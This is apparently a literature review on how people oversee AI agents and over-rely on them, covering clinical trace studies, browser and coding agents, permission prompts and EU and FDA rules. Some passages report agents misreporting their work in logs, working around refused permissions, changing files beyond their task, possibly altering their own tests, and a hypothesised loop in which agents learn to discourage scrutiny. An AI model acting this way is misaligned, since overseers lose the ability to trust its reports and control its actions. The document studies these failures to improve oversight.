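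The physicians compared the traces of the two o3 versions and preferred the one with tools in 84.1% of cases (265 of 315). The figure was highest for treatment (89.6%) and lowest for diagnosis (79.1%). They could also reject both traces, so the other 50 cases may include rejections of both as well as preferences for the version without tools.

However, o3 with tools answered only 110 cases (34.9%) correctly. Even if the physicians preferred its trace every time it was right, at least 155 of the 265 traces they preferred led to a wrong answer. A physician's preference for a trace is therefore poor evidence that its answer is correct. The physicians were not necessarily fooled, since a trace can be better than the alternative and still reach the wrong conclusion.

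The physicians most often preferred a trace because it cited literature or guidelines (119 cases). But they rejected 15 traces because the agent had misapplied the evidence it found, 10 because its text did not match the image, and 4 because it had left a contradiction between tools unresolved. The other 21 rejected traces repeated themselves without making progress. Yan and colleagues did not count how many similar faults the physicians missed.

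The physicians ranked the system's final answer last in 45 of the 50 cases where they rejected the trace of its steps, and first in 153 of the 265 cases where they preferred the trace. A bad step may have made them think less of the answer, or they may have recognised a wrong answer and then judged the steps more harshly.

### Wrong answers ranked first

The physicians ranked the three systems' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted ranking a wrong answer first as over-reliance, and ranking a correct answer second or third as aversion to AI.

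| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | about 205 | about 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 | 67 |
| Share of wrong answers ranked first | 24% | 27% |
| Share of first-ranked answers that were wrong | 32% | about two thirds |
| Correct answers not ranked first | 5 of 110 | 37 of 70 |

A physician who adopted every answer they ranked first would care more about how many of those answers were wrong than about the 24% and 27% that the paper emphasises. Those two figures make the versions look similar, but 49 of 154 first-ranked answers (about 32%) were wrong for o3 with tools, compared with about two thirds for o3 without tools. The version with tools did much better by this measure, partly because it was right more often.

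None of these figures shows how many wrong answers physicians would adopt, because the physicians had to rank one answer first even if all three were wrong. The two versions of o3 gave about 180 correct answers between them, so in at least 135 cases neither was right. If GPT-4o was also wrong in those cases and the physicians ranked the three answers at random, o3 with tools would come first in about 45 of them. That is close to the 49 cases counted as over-reliance, yet the physicians might have refused to use any of the answers.

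The ranking can exaggerate aversion too. When both versions of o3 were right, the physician could rank only one first, and the other counted as a correct answer that the physician distrusted. The version without tools gave 37 correct answers that were not ranked first, and this may explain many of them.

The study therefore measures the physicians' preferences, not whether they adopted an agent's answer. They did not record their own diagnoses, so the study can't show whether an agent changed anyone's mind. They did consider whether an answer would persuade them if they had reached a different judgement, but people may not behave as they predict.

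The comparison has other weaknesses. A language model graded the answers for correctness. The traces with tools included searches and other tool calls, so physicians could probably have guessed which system produced them. Yan and colleagues chose o3 over newer models because the newer ones hid many of these steps from the user, which leaves experts less to check.

### Working through the steps

In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) recorded people's judgements before and after AI advice. Their 233 participants were crowd workers, most with little or no background in fact-checking, who used passages from Wikipedia to judge whether ten claims were true.

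The AI broke each claim into three parts. For example, it split a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services into these parts: that the agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization belong to it. The AI checked each part against the passages and combined the results into a verdict. Its verdict was wrong on three of the ten claims, and in each of those it had made a mistake on at least one part. Participants who saw the steps therefore had a chance to find the error.

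The researchers assigned people to four groups. Everyone judged the claim first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The table gives the average accuracy of their final answers, calculated from the results for each claim.

| What participants did | AI right (7 claims) | AI wrong (3 claims) | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the AI's verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
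| Judged each part themselves, then saw the AI's steps | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Did the same and rated the usefulness of each passage | 74% | 32% | 62% |

Showing people the agent's steps did not help them catch its errors. People who had judged a claim correctly and then received wrong advice kept their answer 73% of the time if they saw only the agent's verdict, but 47% of the time if they also saw its steps. This supports the worry that visible steps make a wrong answer more convincing, although each person could face this situation at most three times.

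People who judged each part themselves before seeing the AI's steps kept their correct answers 65% of the time. He et al. conclude that working through the steps can help when advice is misleading. But overall, this group was no more accurate on the three misleading claims than people who never saw the steps. It did better on two and much worse on the third (15% against 33%). Working through the steps seems to have undone the harm of displaying them, but did not protect people any further.

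Compared with people who were simply shown the AI's steps, those who worked through them were about ten percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong but six points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, working through the steps improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 37% of cases, and this one was wrong in 30%.

Rating the passages made the task more mentally demanding, and the group that did it had the lowest overall accuracy. The researchers had hoped the ratings would make people think more carefully, but an extra task can use up the attention people need for checking.

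Among the people who judged the parts themselves, the half who judged them more accurately got 70% of the whole claims right, compared with 58% for the other half. The more accurate half did better because they made more use of correct advice. The two halves were about equally likely to keep a right answer after wrong advice (56% and 55%), which weakens the apparent support for checking each step. The more accurate half may also have been more able or diligent in general, since the researchers did not assign people to the halves at random.

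Experts might do better than these participants, because they can recognise a false statement without looking it up. The system also used older language models and always followed the same procedure, while a tool-using agent chooses its own steps. Still, the experiment is a reason to test whether showing experts an agent's steps helps them at all.

### Small errors in a long record

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied people checking an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. The participants checked everyday tasks, such as ordering a pizza, rather than work in their own profession.

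The agent, Magentic-UI, displayed its plan, a description of each action, regular screenshots and summaries of groups of steps. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 answers to it were wrong.

In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

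A trace can also be false. In the pizza task, the agent logged that it had put three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log. The browser view beside the log showed the correct information, but finding such mistakes means comparing every statement with what the agent did. Most participants found the full record too long and repetitive to review comfortably.

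In the second study, the researchers tested three shorter ways to present a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants could still open the full trace.

The experts correctly judged 9 of 23 wrong outputs with the flowchart, 12 of 23 with the linked summary and 15 of 23 with the specification. However, each format came with different tasks, so the flowchart's lower score may reflect harder tasks. The specification also took the longest to review.

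Participants' written responses suggest how an agent's steps can mislead. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable or similar to what they would have done. Others felt reassured because the agent gave evidence, even when they had not looked at all of it. As the trachea example showed, a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

Seeing the agent's steps did help when one was missing, since a missing step is easier to see in an outline than a badly performed one. One participant rejected an answer because the agent had skipped a required step, checking whether the author of a review had a child.

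Some evidence also favours diagrams. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed completed tasks that contained errors. They understood the work better and detected more errors with an interactive diagram of the agent's steps than in a prompt-only condition. They succeeded mainly when they compared several sources of evidence. This is consistent with the poor results for the flowchart, because a diagram can be better than little information and still be worse than a list of requirements.

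### A faster interface that raised confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked a specification to the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this interface and four with the original one. Half of the outputs were wrong.

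Participants who correctly rejected a wrong output took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old, a difference of two judgements out of 48. With so few participants, both differences could be due to chance.

The table breaks down the judgements, with the counts calculated from the paper's averages. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

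| Output and judgement | Old interface | Average confidence | New interface | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and rejected | 13 | 3.5 | 13 | 4.2 |
| Wrong but accepted | 11 | 3.6 | 11 | 4.8 |
| Correct and accepted | 22 | 5.0 | 24 | 4.7 |
| Correct but rejected | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | – |

Participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, so the new interface did not reduce over-reliance. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants accepted two more correct outputs with the new interface.

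The new interface may even have made over-reliance harder for users to recognise in themselves. With the old interface, they were less confident when they accepted a wrong output than when they accepted a correct one, but with the new one they were about equally confident in both cases. Someone who rechecks outputs whenever they feel unsure would therefore have had less reason to recheck the wrong ones. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong outputs was the largest effect on confidence in the study, but it rests on only 11 judgements with each interface.

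The green ticks may be partly responsible. The researchers added them by hand, based on what the agent stated in its trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

Participants could use the web, and many repeated the task themselves. This may have hidden a difference between the interfaces, because people who redo the task depend less on how the agent presents its work. Several participants said they would not do this in everyday life, so they might catch fewer errors at work than in the study.

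### Radiologists' ratings of reasoning

Specialists who have tried AI systems with written reasoning tend to rate them highly. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025), two radiologists with more than ten years of experience read each of ten chest X-rays first without AI, then with the AI's list of abnormalities, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report. The system was a single model that wrote out its reasoning, not an agent that called tools.

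The radiologists mostly agreed that the reasoning contained correct statements and made them more confident. They rated the full reasoning higher than the list, including on whether the AI had avoided biasing them towards wrong conclusions. They also noticed at least one wrong step, a "tube" that the model had reported by mistake. In another case, the model detected a displaced trachea that one of them had overlooked.

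Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *NV-Reason-CT* with a newer model, again with two radiologists and ten cases, this time CT scans. The radiologists rated their agreement that the AI had not biased them at an average of 4.95 out of 5. In every rating, they strongly agreed that they would re-examine the scan if the AI's findings differed from their own.

These ratings are self-reports, so a radiologist who accepted a wrong finding without realising it would still say that the AI had not biased them. The pilots in Mosier's study also gave unreliable accounts of their own checking. The CT paper describes its results as preliminary perceptions and says that diagnostic accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

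The time savings are also hard to attribute to the reasoning. In the CT study, the average reported time fell from about 26 minutes to 13, but the radiologists had already read each scan once without the AI. They also received a draft report that they could copy and edit, which may have saved more time than the reasoning did. In the X-ray study, the list of abnormalities came without a draft report, so comparing it with the full reasoning doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning either.

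### Which effects have been tested with clinicians

In studies by Yan and colleagues and Myronenko and colleagues, clinicians noticed some of the wrong steps in agents' traces. The share they noticed is unknown, because the researchers did not first establish which steps were wrong. If physicians object to 15 misapplied sources, for example, those 15 could be nearly all of the misapplied sources in the traces or only a small share.

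Neither study tested whether a wrong step changes a clinician's own finding. The closest evidence comes from tools that give a single result. In the tumour-cell experiment, the participants, mostly pathologists, moved their estimates almost halfway towards the AI's. An agent's measurement could have the same effect, but it might be one line in a long trace. Some clinicians would skip it, and others might accept it without thinking because they were focused on the recommendation.

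There is more evidence about final decisions. In the experiment described earlier, radiologists repeated GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave almost no explanation. But the experiment varied the whole answer, so it could not show how one wrong step would affect the radiologists.

To separate these effects, researchers could give clinicians the same case and independently vary whether one intermediate finding and the final recommendation are correct. When only the finding is wrong, researchers could see whether clinicians copy it into their own reports. Pairing a correct finding with a wrong recommendation would test whether sound steps make a bad conclusion more persuasive. Including a group that saw only the recommendation would show whether displaying the steps helped.

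The clinicians would also have to record their own measurement and decision before seeing the agent's work, then mark any of its steps they thought were wrong. Marking steps might make them more careful than usual, so some clinicians should do the task without marking them. Even if every clinician noticed a wrong step, this would not show that checking the steps is enough to judge the answer, because an agent can change its answer for a reason it does not disclose.

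## Supervising agents at work

In the trace experiments, people knew researchers were testing them, and most of the tasks had little to do with their jobs. Software developers have supervised agents in their daily work for longer than most professionals, and their agents can change files and run commands on systems that other people depend on. The evidence on developers comes mainly from interviews and surveys, so it shows how they say they check their agents' work, but not how many mistakes they miss.

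### Before, during and after a run

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all but one used agents several times a week.

Much of the supervision took place before the agent started work. Developers wrote standing instructions for it and listed things it must never delete. They drafted a plan with the agent, questioned it and split the work into small pieces. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a large project, because it would make an important technical decision, forget it hours later and decide differently elsewhere. Others did little preparation and kept the default settings.

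Developers rarely watched the agent while it worked. Most never chose to read its reasoning, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One developer found that an agent that had gone wrong did not recover when redirected, and that it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers saw little need to watch because they had given the agents small tasks.

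Developers reviewed the agent's code more or less carefully depending on what it was for. One approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on the developer to know exactly how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Reviewing was slow because the developers had not written the code. One spent quite a while working out how to change a font size. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else.

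The researchers identified four shortcuts that developers used in these reviews. The table's last column lists ways each shortcut could fail, but the interviews did not measure how often these failures happen.

| Shortcut | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Take the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did | The agent departs from the plan or carries out a step badly |
| Take passed tests as proof that the code is correct | The tests miss the fault, or the agent wrote them with the same misunderstanding |
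| Skim the changes and the agent's explanations | The explanation is wrong, or the error is in a detail |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | The developer would not recognise a mistake |

One developer released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but a review is a weak check if the reviewer can't recognise an error. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed. That agreement is strong evidence only if the two agents tend to fail on different tasks.

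Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations when there is more output than anyone can inspect. That is plausible, but nobody can say which shortcuts are worth the risk without a count of missed errors.

### Permission requests and fading attention

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about these requests between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 others. The table shows how the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions and supervision said they oversee their agents. They could choose more than one answer.

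| Approach | Share |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let it run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

Only about three in ten said they follow the agent's changes step by step. A larger share interrupt the agent, but they don't necessarily watch it closely, since an occasional glance can be enough to spot a problem. At least ten people said they both interrupt the agent and let it run with little monitoring, presumably at different times or on different tasks.

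Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve them by default. About a third (33.6%) had become less careful over time, and 31.8% watch the agent less closely after it has performed reliably several times. Time pressure also matters. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something would test the code without reading it and release it if it worked. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think they probably understate the decline in care.

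Watching a reliable agent less closely can be sensible, as Moray argued about other automation. It becomes risky when people get so used to permission requests that they stop noticing what each one would allow. One interviewee stopped caring about the requests because they all seemed similar. Still, 76.6% of respondents said they look more carefully at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges.

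Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Users could approve that many even if they read every request carefully. If 95 of every 100 requests are harmless, a careful reader should approve 95. To detect over-reliance, one would have to know how often users approve the harmful ones.

An experiment by Yan, described in the same paper, comes closer to answering this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which overstepped what the agent should do. People explicitly approved most of these. Some participants could write rules in advance, but this blocked less overstepping than asking about each action or having a model review it. These participants set most of their rules to "ask", which sent the decision back to an approval prompt.

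Careful approval is also limited because an agent can do something unwanted while staying within its permissions. One of Salerno's interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change a single project, and it changed other projects too. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

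### An agent that pauses at consequential steps

Agents might use people's attention better if they asked for approval less often, but at more important moments. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents Pista, a Microsoft Excel agent that works this way. It pauses when it changes data or a formula, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It groups minor operations so the user doesn't have to approve each one.

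At each pause, Pista explains what it did and displays the formula, the cells it reads from and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user can check the formula without inspecting all 500. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them on a separate branch and keeps the original version for comparison.

Twelve graduate students and four financial analytics professionals each completed one task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and summarised them at the end. Each task had five requirements.

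| | With pauses | Without pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in participants' explanations of what the agent did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The pauses helped people explain the agent's work (*p* = 0.015) but hardly changed the quality of the result. The number of issues found differed by about six across 16 sessions, and Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. The count also includes problems that the tool itself pointed out, not only those people noticed. The researchers conclude that participants detected errors that a review at the end would have missed, but they base this on what participants said.

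Only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas, the feature that made checking easiest, while 15 explored alternative branches. They also trusted Pista more, and one said this made them feel less need to check thoroughly. Sabouri and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted a wrong step, so the greater trust may have been justified, or it may have been misplaced, like some of the confidence in the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

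### Can supervision erode the skills it needs?

Better interfaces may not be enough if supervising agents makes people worse at it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that it does. Their position paper applies Bainbridge's argument about automation to AI agents and adds that training could make the problem worse. Their evidence is stronger for some steps of the argument than for others:

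| Step in the argument | Evidence they cite | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| People cannot keep up with an agent and approve too readily | Interviews with developers and other self-reports | A count of the errors they approve |
| Extended use of AI weakens skills | Studies of colonoscopy and essay writing | Evidence from people who supervise agents |
| Weaker skills make people worse supervisors of agents | Older research on automation | Tests of the same supervisors over time |
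| Agents trained on careless approvals learn to discourage scrutiny | Research on chatbots that flatter their users | An example of an agent changing this way |

The Polish colonoscopy study had no comparison group. In the essay study, people who wrote with a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone can find a mistake.

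The developer interviews show that people struggle to review an agent's code, but this is not necessarily because they have lost skill. Developers can also find a colleague's code hard to follow simply because they didn't write it. In an unfinished study by Balepur and colleagues, students completed more of a programming task with agents but understood the code less well. Their advantage largely disappeared when they later had to extend the program without an agent. This could have happened because they knew too little about that program, even if they had not become worse programmers.

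Mitchell and colleagues describe the last step as a potential feedback loop. If a tired user approves a confident summary without reading the details, and the developer trains the agent on that approval, the agent may produce more summaries that are easy to approve, which would encourage the user to read even less. The loop occurs only if developers treat approval as a sign of good work. Careful independent checks of the work would weaken it.

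One objection to concerns about over-reliance is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that judging a document found by a search engine is easier than keeping track of an agent carrying out a plan. This is a good reason to expect adapting to agents to be harder, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt.

The paper proposes many remedies, including breaks, rotating supervisors between tasks, regular practice without AI, and having people record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. Most of these ideas come from other settings, and the paper does not test them on people supervising agents. Even in other settings, they do not all work equally well. The veterinary radiologists who recorded their own judgement first, for example, also made less use of correct advice.

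### Tests instead of line-by-line review

Some developers say that checking everything defeats the purpose of using an agent. One told Dhanorkar and colleagues that critiquing each step would not be feasible at the speed the work required. One of Salerno's interviewees complained that having to click something every ten seconds cancelled out the time saved. If an agent takes 40 steps and each takes 90 seconds to check, a complete review takes an hour, so there is little point in delegating a job the person could have done in that time.

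Selective review could be much faster. If only eight of the 40 steps could do lasting harm, checking those would take 12 minutes. But choosing the right eight is difficult, because an early measurement or assumption may look harmless and still make everything after it wrong.

Tests are another substitute. One developer in the Dhanorkar study argued that nobody needs to read the code if people take full responsibility for the tests and the tests fully capture what the software should do. When compilers began translating programs into machine code, checking every machine instruction became impractical, so engineers developed test suites and proofs of correctness. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) compares agents to compilers, but notes that agents also have to interpret vague requests and may alter their own tests.

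Ferris and Bonilla studied a woman without software training who used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform handled scheduling, payroll, note-taking and other tasks. She could not have reviewed the code herself, so she approved each plan and a separate agent reviewed the resulting code. She then tried the software in a private copy of the system before deciding whether to release it. The agents never had access to the live data.

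She also did not assume that a passed test could detect a fault. She had faults deliberately recreated to see whether the tests would fail. This worked well for problems she could anticipate, but several of her automatic checks were misleading:

- Monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had occurred, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running without reporting a failure.
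- A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result.
- A monitor mistook a long but legitimate job for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

A pass rate can make results look better than they are if it leaves out checks that never ran. If 20 of 100 checks never run and 76 of the other 80 pass, a report that counts only the checks that ran will give a pass rate of 95%, although only 76 of the 100 checks passed. Relying on such a report can lead to omission errors.

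The case supports part of the developers' reply. The operator could judge a scheduling page by using it, whatever the code looked like. For things she could not see, such as backups, she still had to find out whether each check measured the right thing and had run. Her reviewing agents came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same faults. The study covers one person and one platform and has no comparison, so it cannot show whether her method produced fewer faults than ordinary code review.

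### What the rules require

Legal rules often rely on human checks as a safeguard. Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people who oversee high-risk AI systems must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override them. These duties do not apply yet because the EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

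Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists what overseers must be able to do, but it does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch or require a trial to measure how many they do catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that governance frameworks in general contain little about whether people can realistically do what is expected of them at each decision. Skitka's training experiment also showed that awareness of automation bias is weak protection by itself.

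In the United States, whether a program counts as a medical device can depend partly on whether it is meant to let clinicians check its recommendations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. One is that the software must not analyse medical images, so the mammography and X-ray programs described earlier would not qualify. The fourth, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

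The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, gives the agency's current interpretation. According to Hardian Health, it more explicitly allows software to give a single recommendation than the 2022 guidance did. This does not necessarily encourage over-reliance, since the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues resisted a single wrong diagnosis better than a list.

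The guidance also covers cases where a clinician may have no time to check. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time-critical decisions as a possible obstacle to independent review, but has not defined "time-critical". A separate article in the National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is. By the same reasoning, a long trace could be an obstacle, because a clinician with time to review one recommendation may not have time to review 40 tool calls.

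According to CITI Program, a provider of research training, the FDA recommends that makers disclose information including the software's inputs, the data behind it, the results of clinical validation and its known limitations. This can help a clinician check a recommendation, but the list does not specifically include how often clinicians catch wrong ones. A maker could validate the software's accuracy without testing it with its users. The prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues also showed that people who have access to information do not always check it.

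Regulators could ask for direct evidence that supervisors catch agents' errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest, among other methods, planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches, much as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays. A supervisor who caught 15 of 20 planted errors would have an estimated detection rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. A precise estimate would need many more errors or several supervisors, and the planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the agent's own. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff instead of improving supervision.
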